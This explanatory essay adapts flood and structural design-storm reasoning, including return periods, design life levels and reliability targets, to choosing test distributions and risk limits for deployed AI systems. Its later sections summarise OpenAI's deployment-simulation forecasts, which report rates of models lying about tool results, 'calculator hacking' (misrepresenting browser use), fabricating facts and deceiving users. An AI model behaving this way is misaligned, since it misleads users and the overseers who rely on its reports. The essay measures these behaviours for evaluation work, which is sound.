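# Choosing what to test AI systems on when conditions of use move beyond past experience

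## Test distributions, design storms and the reliance on past records

Evaluators run an AI system on a limited number of test cases and judge from the results how it will behave in use. The cases usually come from past records, such as conversation logs, tasks people have set and reported failures. When users, tasks or stakes change, the rare conditions that cause the worst failures may be missing from the tests. Engineers who design dams, bridges and drains face a similar problem, because they use past storms to decide what a structure must survive in a changing climate. Much of their standard procedure carries over to AI. The main obstacle is that conditions of AI use have no agreed scale of severity, whereas engineers can measure rain in millimetres.

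On July 17, 2026, a storm in Cincinnati, Ohio, exceeded the local design standard for sewers. The public radio station WVXU, in *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?*, reported 5.07 inches (129 mm) of rain in three hours over a few neighbourhoods on the city's east side. A three-hour storm with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring there in any year starts at 4.83 inches. The Metropolitan Sewer District, which runs the local sewers, designs new ones for a storm with a one-in-ten yearly chance. Its director, Diana Christy, told county commissioners that the sewers had not failed and that the system was "simply overwhelmed". The district's chief engineer, Reese Johnson, said in WCPO's *Crews responds to hundreds of sewer backup reports as Cincinnati recovers* (2026) that "a concrete pipe can't expand to fit a larger storm". One person died, and within two weeks the district had received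 nearly 1,900 reports of sewer backups, according to WVXU's *Hamilton County continues to assess flash flooding damage* (2026).

The sewers carried as much water as their designers intended, but basements still flooded. An AI system can likewise pass a well-designed set of tests and then face a condition harsher than any the tests covered.

One storm is not enough to show whether the design standard was out of date. The flood may have been bad luck, a risk openly accepted when the standard was set, or heavy storms may have become more likely than the estimates behind the standard. The official rainfall tables, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes as Atlas 14, use data only up to 2000. WVXU cites an analysis by the nonprofit Climate Central that found average rainfall intensity in Cincinnati rose 10% between 1970 and 2025. Newer tables alone would probably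 not have prevented the basement flooding, because a district that designs for a ten-year storm has chosen not to provide for a 1,000-year one, whatever size the tables give for it.

### Records, distributions and rare events

Engineers and AI evaluators both estimate present conditions from a *record* of past observations. For a drain these are rain gauge readings, and for a chatbot they might be logged conversations. Records contain mistakes. Cincinnati officials at first announced 5 to 6 inches of rain in an hour, which no gauge had measured. An official at the sewer district thinks someone reported a momentary peak rate as an hourly total. Even the later figures differ from gauge to gauge. A NOAA meteorologist quoted in Axios' *Cincy preps for a future of more extreme weather* (2026) gave 5.04 inches in 90 minutes for one gauge in the Oakley neighbourhood, which is much heavier rain than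 the sewer district's 5.07 inches in three hours.

The *test distribution* is the set of conditions an evaluation draws its cases from and how often each occurs. The *deployment distribution* is the set of conditions the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. If 2% of test conversations and 30% of real ones are in Spanish, the two distributions differ even though both contain Spanish. Evaluators cannot observe next year's deployment distribution, so they use past records in its place. The *tail* of a distribution is its rare, extreme end, which includes the worst storms and has the fewest observations.

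An *exceedance probability* is the chance that a condition is worse than a stated level within a stated period or number of uses. The *return period* is the average time between events worse than that level in an unchanging climate, and equals one divided by the yearly exceedance probability. A flood with a 1% yearly exceedance probability therefore has a return period of 100 years, which is why people call it a 100-year flood.

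The name misleads many people into expecting a century of safety between floods. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, gives the example of the Embarras River in Illinois. Over 98 years, the gaps between its "10-year floods" ran from 4 to 28 years, with an average of about 10. The chance of a rare event also builds up over time. A house in the 100-year floodplain has a 99% chance of escaping such a flood in any one year. If the years are independent, its chance of escaping for the whole of a 30-year mortgage is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. The chance of at least one flood is the remainder:

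1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

A storm with yearly probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of occurring at least once in n years. Over 30 years, the chance is 96% for a ten-year storm, the standard for new sewers in Cincinnati, and 3% for a 1,000-year storm. Some engineers avoid the confusion by setting the risk for the whole planned period of use from the start, using what they call a design life level.

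The chance of a 1,000-year storm increases with the number of places considered, just as it does with the number of years. The 1,000-year figure applies to one location and one duration of rain, and Atlas 14 has 19 durations, from five minutes to 60 days. WVXU points out that the yearly chance of a 1,000-year storm somewhere in Greater Cincinnati is therefore higher than 0.1%. If the area had 100 independent locations, the chance would be nearly 10%.

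This arithmetic keeps p the same every year. It assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the probabilities of events do not change over time. Atlas 14 relies on the same assumption. NOAA is dropping it for the successor, Atlas 15, and the pilot version for Montana already uses climate models to project how rainfall probabilities will change. Hydrologists still dispute when departing from stationarity is worth the extra uncertainty. Shetty and Ghosh (2026), in *The Art of Resilient Substation Design for 500-Year Storm Events*, write that design storms of the Atlas 14 type now underestimate observed and projected extremes by roughly 20–50%. Because their figure combines storms that have happened with storms that models predict, it is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size in any one city.

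### The design storm procedure

A *design storm* is a storm of stated size and rarity that a structure must withstand. Engineers derive and use it in four steps.

Engineers begin by choosing a tolerable risk, or a government chooses it for them. The choice depends more on money and consequences than on hydrology. In the 1960s the US government based its flood insurance programme on the 1% flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. USGS recounts that this seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and overly strict regulation. Cincinnati accepts ten times that yearly risk for new sewers because larger ones would be very expensive, partly because earlier generations filled in creeks and built houses on top of them. The Milwaukee Metropolitan Sewerage District (2025) uses the 100-year storm for its flood management projects, but in August 2025 the district was hit by what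 the National Weather Service called a 1,000-year storm. Engineers may require more protection where one failure can spread. Shetty and Ghosh want electrical substations to withstand the 500-year flood, since water at a few sites can cut power across a region.

The engineer then finds the load with the chosen rarity. For a river, hydrologists take the highest flow in each year of the record, fit a probability curve to those yearly peaks, and read off the flow that has the chosen exceedance probability. USGS, in *100 year flood*, sets ten years of data as the minimum and warns that the estimate changes as new data arrive, especially after a huge flood. For rain, the engineer must also choose a duration. In Cincinnati the 1,000-year storm is 4.83 inches over three hours but 7.46 inches over 24, so the July rain would have been well below the 1,000-year level if it had fallen over a whole day.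 No gauge has run for 1,000 years, so figures for such rare storms come from extending a fitted curve beyond most or all of the observations, a technique known as extreme value fitting.

The engineer then calculates whether the pipes can carry the water that the design storm would send into them. This calculation covers only the kinds of failure the engineer thought to include, and in July much of the water bypassed the pipes. Christy told the Cincinnati Business Courier, in an article included in Cincinnati's *Environmental Advisory Board Meeting Agenda* (2026), that in some areas rain ran down the streets and into buildings without entering the storm inlets. Larger pipes would have done little to protect those buildings.

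Last, the engineer adds a margin, because the load is only an estimate. USGS illustrates the uncertainty with the Big Piney River in Missouri. Its analysts are 90% sure that the 1% flood there would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. That flood could therefore rise above a floor built at exactly 20.6 feet to stay clear of it. Raising the floor another two or three feet would cover most of that error. It would not cover larger floods caused by a change such as new paving upstream, unless the engineer had allowed for that separately.

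### The same steps for an AI system

In AI evaluation, the load is a condition of use: who is asking, for what, at what length, with which tools and with what at stake. The structure is the AI system, which includes the model and the software around it. Failure is a behaviour the evaluator has declared unacceptable.

| Step | Drain | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a tolerable risk | Yearly chance of a storm that the drain need not carry | Chance of an unacceptable behaviour over a stated number of uses |
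| Find the load with that rarity | Depth of rain over a given duration, from rainfall tables | Conditions of use that are about that rare, from logs or other evidence |
| Check the structure | Calculate whether the pipes carry the flow | Run the system repeatedly under those conditions |
| Add a margin | Build larger or higher than the calculation requires | Permit only conditions milder than the worst ones the system has passed |

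The lack of a severity scale causes the problem in the second row. Before July 2026, the wettest day in the data for Cincinnati's Lunken Airport was in March 1964, with 4.73 inches of rain. In July 2026, parts of the city got more than that in three hours. The tables still had a figure to compare it with, because rainfall is measured on a single scale and a curve can be extended along it past the largest observation. Conditions of AI use have no such scale. It is not clear whether a 200-message conversation about insulin doses is a more severe test than a single short message from someone in distress, or by how much. An evaluator can measure some things, such as the length of a task or the number of tools involved, and check whether failures increase with them, but a short task may still do far more harm than a long one.

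According to USGS, a 100-year storm does not always produce a 100-year flood, because the size of the flood also depends on how wet the soil already is and how much of the river basin the storm covers. Hydrologists can at least measure both and include them in a model of how water moves.

The check in the third row also takes more work for AI. A pipe of known size and slope has a capacity that an engineer can calculate. A language model can respond acceptably to the same request 999 times and unacceptably once, so a single pass proves little. The evaluator needs two quantities for each kind of condition: its share of use, w, and the chance f that the system fails when it meets that condition. Over n uses,

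expected failures = n × (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …),

with one term for every kind of condition.

### How future use can outrun the record

The formula can give the wrong result if n is wrong, if the shares are wrong, or if a term is missing. For example, suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and the unacceptable behaviour is recommending a dangerous dose. This happens once in a million conversations for ordinary questions. It happens once in a thousand for patients who take ten or more medicines, but they account for only 0.1% of conversations. The two groups therefore contribute about equally to the overall rate of two failures per million conversations.

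The amount of use can grow while the kind of use stays the same. A pilot of 100,000 conversations would most likely show no failures, since the expected number is 0.2. When the chain opens the assistant to the whole country and holds 10 million conversations a year, it should expect about 20 failures a year. The pilot's test distribution was accurate, but the sample was too small for the absence of failures to be strong evidence about a service a hundred times larger. Risk accumulates in the same way for a sewer that must last for decades or a city with many neighbourhoods.

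A change in the mix of known kinds of question does more harm in this example. Suppose hospitals start sending discharged patients to the assistant, and the share of conversations with people on ten or more medicines rises from 0.1% to 10%. The expected number of failures rises from 20 a year to about 1,000, although the assistant has not changed and every kind of question was already in the logs. The pilot would have given little warning, because it included only about 100 such patients and had roughly a one-in-ten chance of catching even one failure among them. Cincinnati officials see a similar change in their weather, according to Axios. They say the city is getting its rain in heavier, shorter bursts, but not much more of it overall. Climate Central's figures show the yearly total rising too, by 6.8 inches, so the city may be seeing both kinds of change at once.

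Finally, the chain might let the assistant order repeat prescriptions by itself, and customers might send their own AI agents to deal with it. The pilot contains no conversations of this kind, so the evaluator has no w or f to put into the formula. Collecting more of the old conversations would make the existing terms more precise but would not help estimate the new one. To learn anything about it before launch, the evaluator has to invent the conditions and test the assistant under them.

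## Setting the acceptable risk for the whole period of use

Someone has to decide how much risk a system may carry, and for how long, before evaluators can judge whether a test result is good enough. Cincinnati sets the acceptable risk for new sewers at a one-in-ten chance each year. A yearly figure is enough when the risk stays the same, but when it changes from year to year, engineers can instead set one figure for the whole time a structure will be in use. Evaluators can do the same for an AI system whose users and tasks change from month to month.

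### Why the return period breaks down

In an unchanging climate, an engineer who knows the return period T of a flood level also knows the yearly chance of a higher flood, the average wait for one and the number to expect in a century. The risk over a life of N years follows from the earlier formula, with p = 1/T:

risk = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N.

When the yearly chance changes, no single T gives all of these. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, imagine a flood level that the water would exceed once in 100 years on average in the climate of 2015, once in 90 years in the climate of 2065 and once in 70 years in the climate of 2100. A dike built to that level and used from 2015 to 2064 runs a smaller risk than an identical dike used from 2065 to 2114, although both last 50 years. The engineer therefore needs to know the dates of use as well as their length. If p_t is the chance of an exceedance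 in year t,

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_t).

This gives the same answer as the first formula when every p_t equals 1/T. When the yearly chances are small, it is very close to 1 − e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N), so the risk depends almost entirely on their sum.

Both formulas treat the years as independent, but floods often come in clusters. If the yearly chances stay the same, clustering makes a structure less likely to face any flood at all and more likely to face several. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes*, by Cheng, Peng and colleagues, therefore estimates clustering separately from the size of the worst event, and applies the method to river flows and flood insurance claims in Texas and Florida.

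### What hydrologists use instead

One option is to keep the return period but redefine it as an expected waiting time. The hydrologists Salas and Obeysekera did this in 2014. In their version, which *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) restates, the return period is the average time from a chosen starting year to the first exceedance:

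expected wait = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

The sum includes every future year, so the average wait depends on what happens long after the structure has gone. The average is also less informative when conditions change. Read and Vogel (2016) point out in *Hazard function analysis for flood planning under nonstationarity* that waiting times follow an exponential distribution when conditions are stationary. The average then determines the probability of a wait of any given length. In a changing climate, two rivers can have the same average wait but very different risks over the next 30 years. If the yearly chance of a flood falls fast enough, the average wait is infinite, however dangerous the first few years are.

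Another option is to set a limit on the expected number of events over the whole period. Rootzén and Katz cite Laurent and Parey (2007), who define the 100-year temperature as the one that should be exceeded once, on average, in the next 100 years. The yearly chances of exceedance then add up to one, and the risk of at least one exceedance is about 1 − e^−1, or 63%. That risk stays at 63% whatever the length of the period, which is far too high if one exceedance would be catastrophic. An engineer could avoid this by setting the expected number at 0.05, which gives a risk of about 5%. Expected numbers are most useful when failures are minor and each does about the same damage, because the total damage then grows with the number of failures.

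Rootzén and Katz propose the *design life level*. The engineer chooses a period of use and an acceptable chance of at least one exceedance during it, then finds the level with that chance. This matches the decision an owner faces, but it doesn't account for anything after the period ends, when in the period the risk falls, or whether there is one flood or five. The result also depends on the planned life, and many structures stay in use longer than planned.

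A variant, the *minimax design life level*, caps the chance of an exceedance in each year. It protects people who depend on the structure in its last and often riskiest years. But it doesn't limit the total risk over the structure's life, so a structure that stands twice as long can have about twice the risk.

Limiting the risk over the whole period and limiting it in each year can lead to very different designs. Rootzén and Katz estimated how warm the coldest night of the winter could become in Fort Collins, Colorado, between 2021 and 2100. They estimated a 10% chance that it would exceed 24°F at least once in those 80 years. Nearly all of that risk came late in the period, as the yearly chance rose from negligible in 2021 to 2.1% in 2100. Keeping the chance below 0.2% in every year required a level of 40°F.

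### A dike built for 50 years

Rootzén and Katz use the example of a hypothetical dike. They assume that the highest water level each year follows a generalized extreme value distribution, the standard family of distributions for yearly maxima. The location parameter sets the typical yearly peak, the scale parameter sets how much the peaks vary, and the shape parameter sets how quickly very high peaks become rare. In the example, the location and scale both start at 1 in 2015 and rise by 0.002 a year, while the shape stays at 0.1.

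Suppose the owner accepts a 5% risk of at least one flood over the dike from 2015 to 2064. If the climate stayed as it was in 2015, the formula 1 − (1 − 1/T)^50 = 0.05 would give a return period T of 975 years, which corresponds to a water level of 10.9 m. Including the trend raises the level to 11.5 m. The table compares these levels with those from the other criteria. Rootzén and Katz give the three higher levels, and the remaining figures follow from their equations.

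| Criterion | Water level | Risk of at least one higher flood, 2015–2064 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One flood expected in the 50 years | about 6 m | 63% |
| 5% risk, assuming the climate of 2015 throughout | 10.9 m | 6.5% |
| 5% risk, with the trend (design life level) | 11.5 m | 5% |
| At most 0.1% in any one year | 12.0 m | 4% |

In this example, designing the dike for a fixed climate raises the risk only from 5% to 6.5%. The error grows with time, and a dike for 2065–2114 would need to be 12.6 m high to meet the same 5% target.

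Expected waiting time is a much worse measure because it depends on the climate after the dike's planned life. For the 11.5 m dike, the average wait until the first flood over the top is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, when the planned life ends, although the dike and its 5% risk are the same in both cases. The yearly chance of such a flood rises from about 1 in 1,300 in 2015 to about 1 in 780 in 2064, and if it then stays there, the centuries that follow determine most of the average.

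Unlike the owner of a real dike, the owner of the invented dike knows the distribution exactly. Rootzén and Katz used 75 years of winter rainfall data from Manjimup, a town in Western Australia, to estimate that the heaviest daily rainfall of 2011–2060 had a 5% chance of exceeding 121 mm. The standard error of that level was 36 mm, or about 30%, while the trend changed the height of the invented dike by about 5%. Some engineers would therefore keep the fixed-climate estimate and add a safety factor. Rootzén and Katz prefer to calculate the risk directly, because they expect climate trends to accelerate.

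The method also lets engineers apply an old standard to new conditions without renegotiating it. Raillard, Poppeschi and colleagues (2026) do this for offshore wind farms along the French coast in *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate*. Designers customarily use the 100-year wave height, which in a stationary climate has a 74% chance of never being exceeded during a wind farm's 30 years of use. Raillard and colleagues look for the wave height that keeps this chance at 74% when the wave climate changes by month and by year. They take the acceptable risk from the customary standard, but AI evaluators have no such standard and have to choose the figure themselves.

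### Counting exposure in uses

A dike is exposed to floods simply by standing there, whereas an AI system is exposed each time someone uses it. An evaluator can split the planned period of use into months, with n_m tasks in month m and a chance f_m that any one task ends in a serious failure. Then

risk = 1 − ∏(1 − f_m)^(n_m) ≈ 1 − e^−(n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + …).

The sum in the exponent is the expected number of failures over the whole period.

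A hypothetical service will handle 1 million tasks in its first month and run for 12 months. Its owner accepts a 5% risk of at least one serious failure in that time. If nothing changes, the service will handle 12 million tasks, and the tolerable failure rate is −ln(0.95) divided by 12 million, or about 4.3 per billion tasks.

Now suppose that the number of tasks grows by 10% a month, and that the failure rate does too, because users bring harder work as they come to trust the service. The expected number of failures then grows by 21% a month, and the same starting rate leads to a 16% risk over the year. To keep the risk at 5%, the service would have to start at 1.2 failures per billion tasks.

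| Change each month | Risk over the year, starting at 4.3 failures per billion tasks | Starting rate that keeps the risk at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 4.3 per billion |
| Tasks grow by 10% | 9% | 2.4 per billion |
| Tasks and failure rate each grow by 10% | 16% | 1.2 per billion |
| Tasks and failure rate each grow by 20% | 53% | 0.29 per billion |

The risk depends heavily on the assumed growth. In the dike example, a trend spread over 50 years added 1.5 percentage points to the risk. Here, 12 months of 10% growth more than triples the risk and puts almost half of it in the last three months, so an owner who looks only at the first quarter will greatly underestimate the risk in December.

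Expected waiting time is misleading here, as it is for the dike. A service that starts at 1.2 failures per billion and grows by 10% a month has a 5% risk of a serious failure during the planned year, whether or not the growth continues after month 12. But the average wait until the first serious failure is about two years if the growth continues and about nine years if it stops.

The owner also has to say what the 5% covers. Suppose the developer replaces the model every month and allows each version its own 5%. The risk of at least one serious failure over the year is then 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A company that runs 20 services for a year, each with its own 5%, has a 64% chance of at least one serious failure. It makes more sense to set one limit for everything the owner is responsible for and then divide it among versions and services.

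These calculations treat failures as independent, but AI failures often are not. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one flaw that users discover may cause thousands of failures within a day. As with clustered floods, the chance of at least one failure may be lower than the formula gives, but a bad month will be much worse. An owner who cares about the total harm also needs a limit on the number of failures.

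It is very hard to show by plain testing that the service meets its target. If an evaluator runs n independent tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate of 4.3 per billion, the evaluator needs about 700 million tests without a serious failure, which is 58 times as many tasks as the service will handle in its lifetime. For a service of any size, demonstrating a 5% lifetime risk at that level of confidence takes about 58 failure-free lifetimes, and the tests must also match the conditions of use. Showing the starting rate of 1.2 per billion would take about 2.5 billion tests, and the 10% growth would still be an assumption. Statistical methods exist for estimating rates too low to observe, but they need further assumptions about how failures become rarer.

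### Setting the target by consequence

Engineers group structures by how much harm a failure would do and set stricter targets for the more dangerous groups.

ASCE 7, the main US standard for the loads that buildings must withstand, has four risk categories, and a 2023 supplement sets the flood that buildings in each category must withstand. FEMA's *Building Designer's Guide to Calculating Flood Loads Using ASCE 7-22 Supplement 2*, from the US emergency management agency, explains that the choice of flood is based on the chance that it will occur during a building's useful life of at least 50 years. Minor buildings such as storage sheds must withstand the 100-year flood, which has a 39% chance of occurring in 50 years. Ordinary homes and offices must withstand the 500-year flood (10%), schools and large halls the 750-year flood (6%), and hospitals and other essential buildings the 1,000-year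 flood (5%).

Earlier editions used the 100-year flood for all of them. According to *Major Changes to ASCE 7-22 Flood Loads* (Coulbourne, Cox and Mandrick, 2024), this fell short of the standard's own reliability targets. The older editions tried to compensate in some coastal zones by doubling the calculated force of the water, which makes the walls stronger but does not raise the assumed water height. Coastal designers must now also add at least 50 years of sea level rise, at the historical rate or faster. Rivers have no such addition, so the 50-year percentages still assume stationarity there.

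Engineers set much lower probabilities for structural failure than for a flood above the design level, since such a flood does not necessarily bring a building down. In *Target Reliability*, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of engineers, recommends yearly limits on the probability of failure. At a normal cost of safety, these are about 1 in 10,000 for farm buildings, 1 in 100,000 for offices and apartments, and 1 in 200,000 for hospitals and main bridges. The limits are looser where extra safety is expensive and tighter where it is cheap, because they come from weighing the cost of a stronger structure against the losses it would prevent. If a failure would cost more than about ten times as much as construction and the loss would also be large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not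 be built at all.

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, likewise have three reliability classes based on the consequences of failure. Each class has a target reliability index, β, which corresponds to a failure probability of Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A β of 3.7 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. For dams, the US Bureau of Reclamation relates the tolerable probability of failure to the number of people a failure would kill. To keep expected deaths constant, a dam whose failure would kill 100 people must be one-tenth as likely to fail as one whose failure would kill ten.

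Aviation may be a closer model for AI because its risk limits are set per hour of use. Under US guidance for airliners, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should have a probability below about one in a billion per flight-hour.

Suggestions for AI mostly borrow figures from such industries. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer compares AI with them. MIRI is a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, but the essay presents the author's own views. The author writes that companies with well-run refineries routinely accept, at most, a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. For the risk of killing everyone, the author cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided to leave the Manhattan Project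 if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The author also wants AI companies to state their *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safeguards, and knew of no major company that had published a concrete estimate.

For a service with millions of users, the number of deaths these limits allow depends on whether they apply to the service as a whole or to each user separately. If the pharmacy assistant from the previous section, with its 10 million conversations a year, had to meet the refinery limit as a whole, it could cause one death in 100 billion conversations. If the limit applied to each of a million customers separately, the assistant could cause 100 deaths a year and still comply, which is a million times as many. The essay doesn't cover how to add up risks across many people. Applying Compton's limit to the 12-month service would allow one catastrophe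 in 4 trillion tasks.

### Targets that nobody can verify

The objection to such a target is that nobody can check whether an AI system meets it. The MIRI essay itself gives the reason, which is that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed models of how a plant works, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. A company that announces a rate of 1.2 failures per billion tasks may be claiming precision that no evidence supports.

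Structural engineers cannot verify their targets by observation either. Confirming the 5% risk for the dike would take 58 lifetimes without a flood, or 2,900 years with no change in the climate or the river beyond the assumed trend. Engineers instead calculate the probabilities from models, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Croce, Formichi and Landi, in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, call the reliability index "a relative measure of the structural safety". When they calculated it for the same steel frame under several assumed distributions of wind speed, one with a heavier tail made the frame look much less reliable.

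*Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, by Markova, Sousa and colleagues, compares beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls designed under the national rules of 20 European countries. The calculated reliability indices ranged from 2.9 to 6.8. Taken literally, these correspond to failure probabilities from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 200 billion. It is hard to believe that anyone knows a wall's chance of failing that precisely. The numbers are still useful, because engineers who calculate them in the same way can compare designs and find the weak ones. Markova and colleagues used theirs to identify national rules that fell below the European target.

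This answers only part of the objection. JCSS checked its targets against statistical observations and calibration studies, and AI has no comparable stock of long-used systems to calibrate against. The JCSS targets also leave out failures from human error or ignorance, which builders are supposed to control through inspection and quality assurance. An AI target that excluded behaviour the developer did not foresee would leave out much of the risk that evaluators worry about.

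It is also unclear whether this much uncertainty should make the target stricter or looser. JCSS advises a looser target when loads or strengths vary by more than about 40%, since high reliability would then cost too much. Rootzén and Katz suggest accepting less risk when the model is in doubt, though they do not know how much less. The JCSS advice makes sense for structures whose failure costs a few times what they cost to build. The case for a stricter target is stronger for an AI system that could do harm far beyond its own cost.

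An owner can use even an unverifiable target to work out how much use the available evidence supports. Suppose an evaluator runs 3 million realistic tests and sees no serious failure. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about one in a million. At that rate, the risk of at least one serious failure reaches 5% after about 51,000 tasks, which is less than two days' work for a service that handles a million a month. The owner can limit the release to that number, or have a person approve each consequential action so that fewer errors become serious failures. An owner who wants to run all 12 million planned tasks has to accept that the tests support a 5% risk for less than half a percent of them, and that the claim of a 5% risk for the whole period rests on something other than the tests.

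## Sampling current conditions of use

To build tests that match real use, evaluators can start with a random sample of how people use the system now and later correct it for expected changes. Each kind of conversation appears in the sample in proportion to its share of use, w, so the fraction of sampled cases that end in failure estimates the sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where f is the failure rate for each kind. This saves evaluators from having to list the kinds or measure their shares.

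OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a method of this type, called *deployment simulation*, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The procedure has five steps.

1. Evaluators pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and remove everything after it, including the current model's answer.
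2. The new model writes its own answer to that message, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Evaluators fix a grading instruction for each behaviour, and another language model applies it to every answer. The share of answers it flags becomes the forecast, which the evaluators record and leave alone.
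5. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

A hydrologist can run a whole recorded storm through a model of a new drain because the drain doesn't affect the rain. In a conversation, each user message responds to the previous answer, so once a new model answers differently, the rest of the recording may no longer fit. Williams and colleagues therefore regenerate only one answer. They tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

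That may not hold for systems that work alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

The sampling unit also affects how to read the results. Evaluators draw messages rather than conversations, so a conversation with 50 user messages is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single message, and the failure rates are per answer. An owner who has set a limit per conversation needs to convert these rates. If failures are independent and each conversation has ten answers, one failure per 100,000 answers means about one per 10,000 conversations.

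### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, help with violent crime and lying about the results of tools.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but not entirely pre-release.

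The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The other assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

For the nine types of disallowed content where both methods gave forecasts, simulation was much better than difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so could not show a change. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and difficult prompts in 16. Across all 20 behaviours, simulation correctly predicted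 the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

The forecast rates were also often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much the error varied.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
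| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast, whereas using the GPT-5.2 rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

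Simulation also did not beat the assumption of no change on the average registered score, which measures how surprising the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were correct. Simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). This average depends largely on a few common behaviours, and simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. A rare but catastrophic behaviour would hardly affect the score, so an evaluator who cares most about such behaviours should look at the errors one by one.

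Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. An evaluator does not know before release which behaviours will change that much.

### Unrealistic tools and outdated prompts

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because users have started asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations.

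The first test replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, collected after release. Because the prompts came from the model's actual use, any gap between the replayed rate and the real one had to come from the replay itself, apart from chance. The second test compared this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2 conversations. Both replays used the same model and setting, so the difference between them measured the effect of outdated prompts.

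The largest errors came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software, since fixed, that sampled answers differently from the live product. Reproducing tools realistically is a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file system may return something different on the day of the test.

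This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the result comes from one pair of models that were released a few months apart and used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If GPT-5.4 had gained the ability to spend users' money, the old prompts would probably have been a much larger source of error.

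Evaluators can remove part of the replay error by simulating both models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, compares simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated GPT-5.5 on the same kind of traffic. If a flaw in the simulation raises both rates by half, their ratio stays the same. The card forecast, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. It also reports the median replay error for GPT-5.5, which was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception.

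The same card shows how easily the last step can fail. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not check them fairly, because it had changed the simulation so much that the new measurements were not comparable. Evaluators who expect to improve the method should keep the old graders and software working until they have checked the forecasts.

### How far back to sample

More years of data usually improve a flood estimate, as long as the climate and the river basin have stayed much the same. A longer window of conversations likewise contains more rare cases and covers seasonal patterns such as school exams, but it also contains more of the kinds of prompts that users no longer send.

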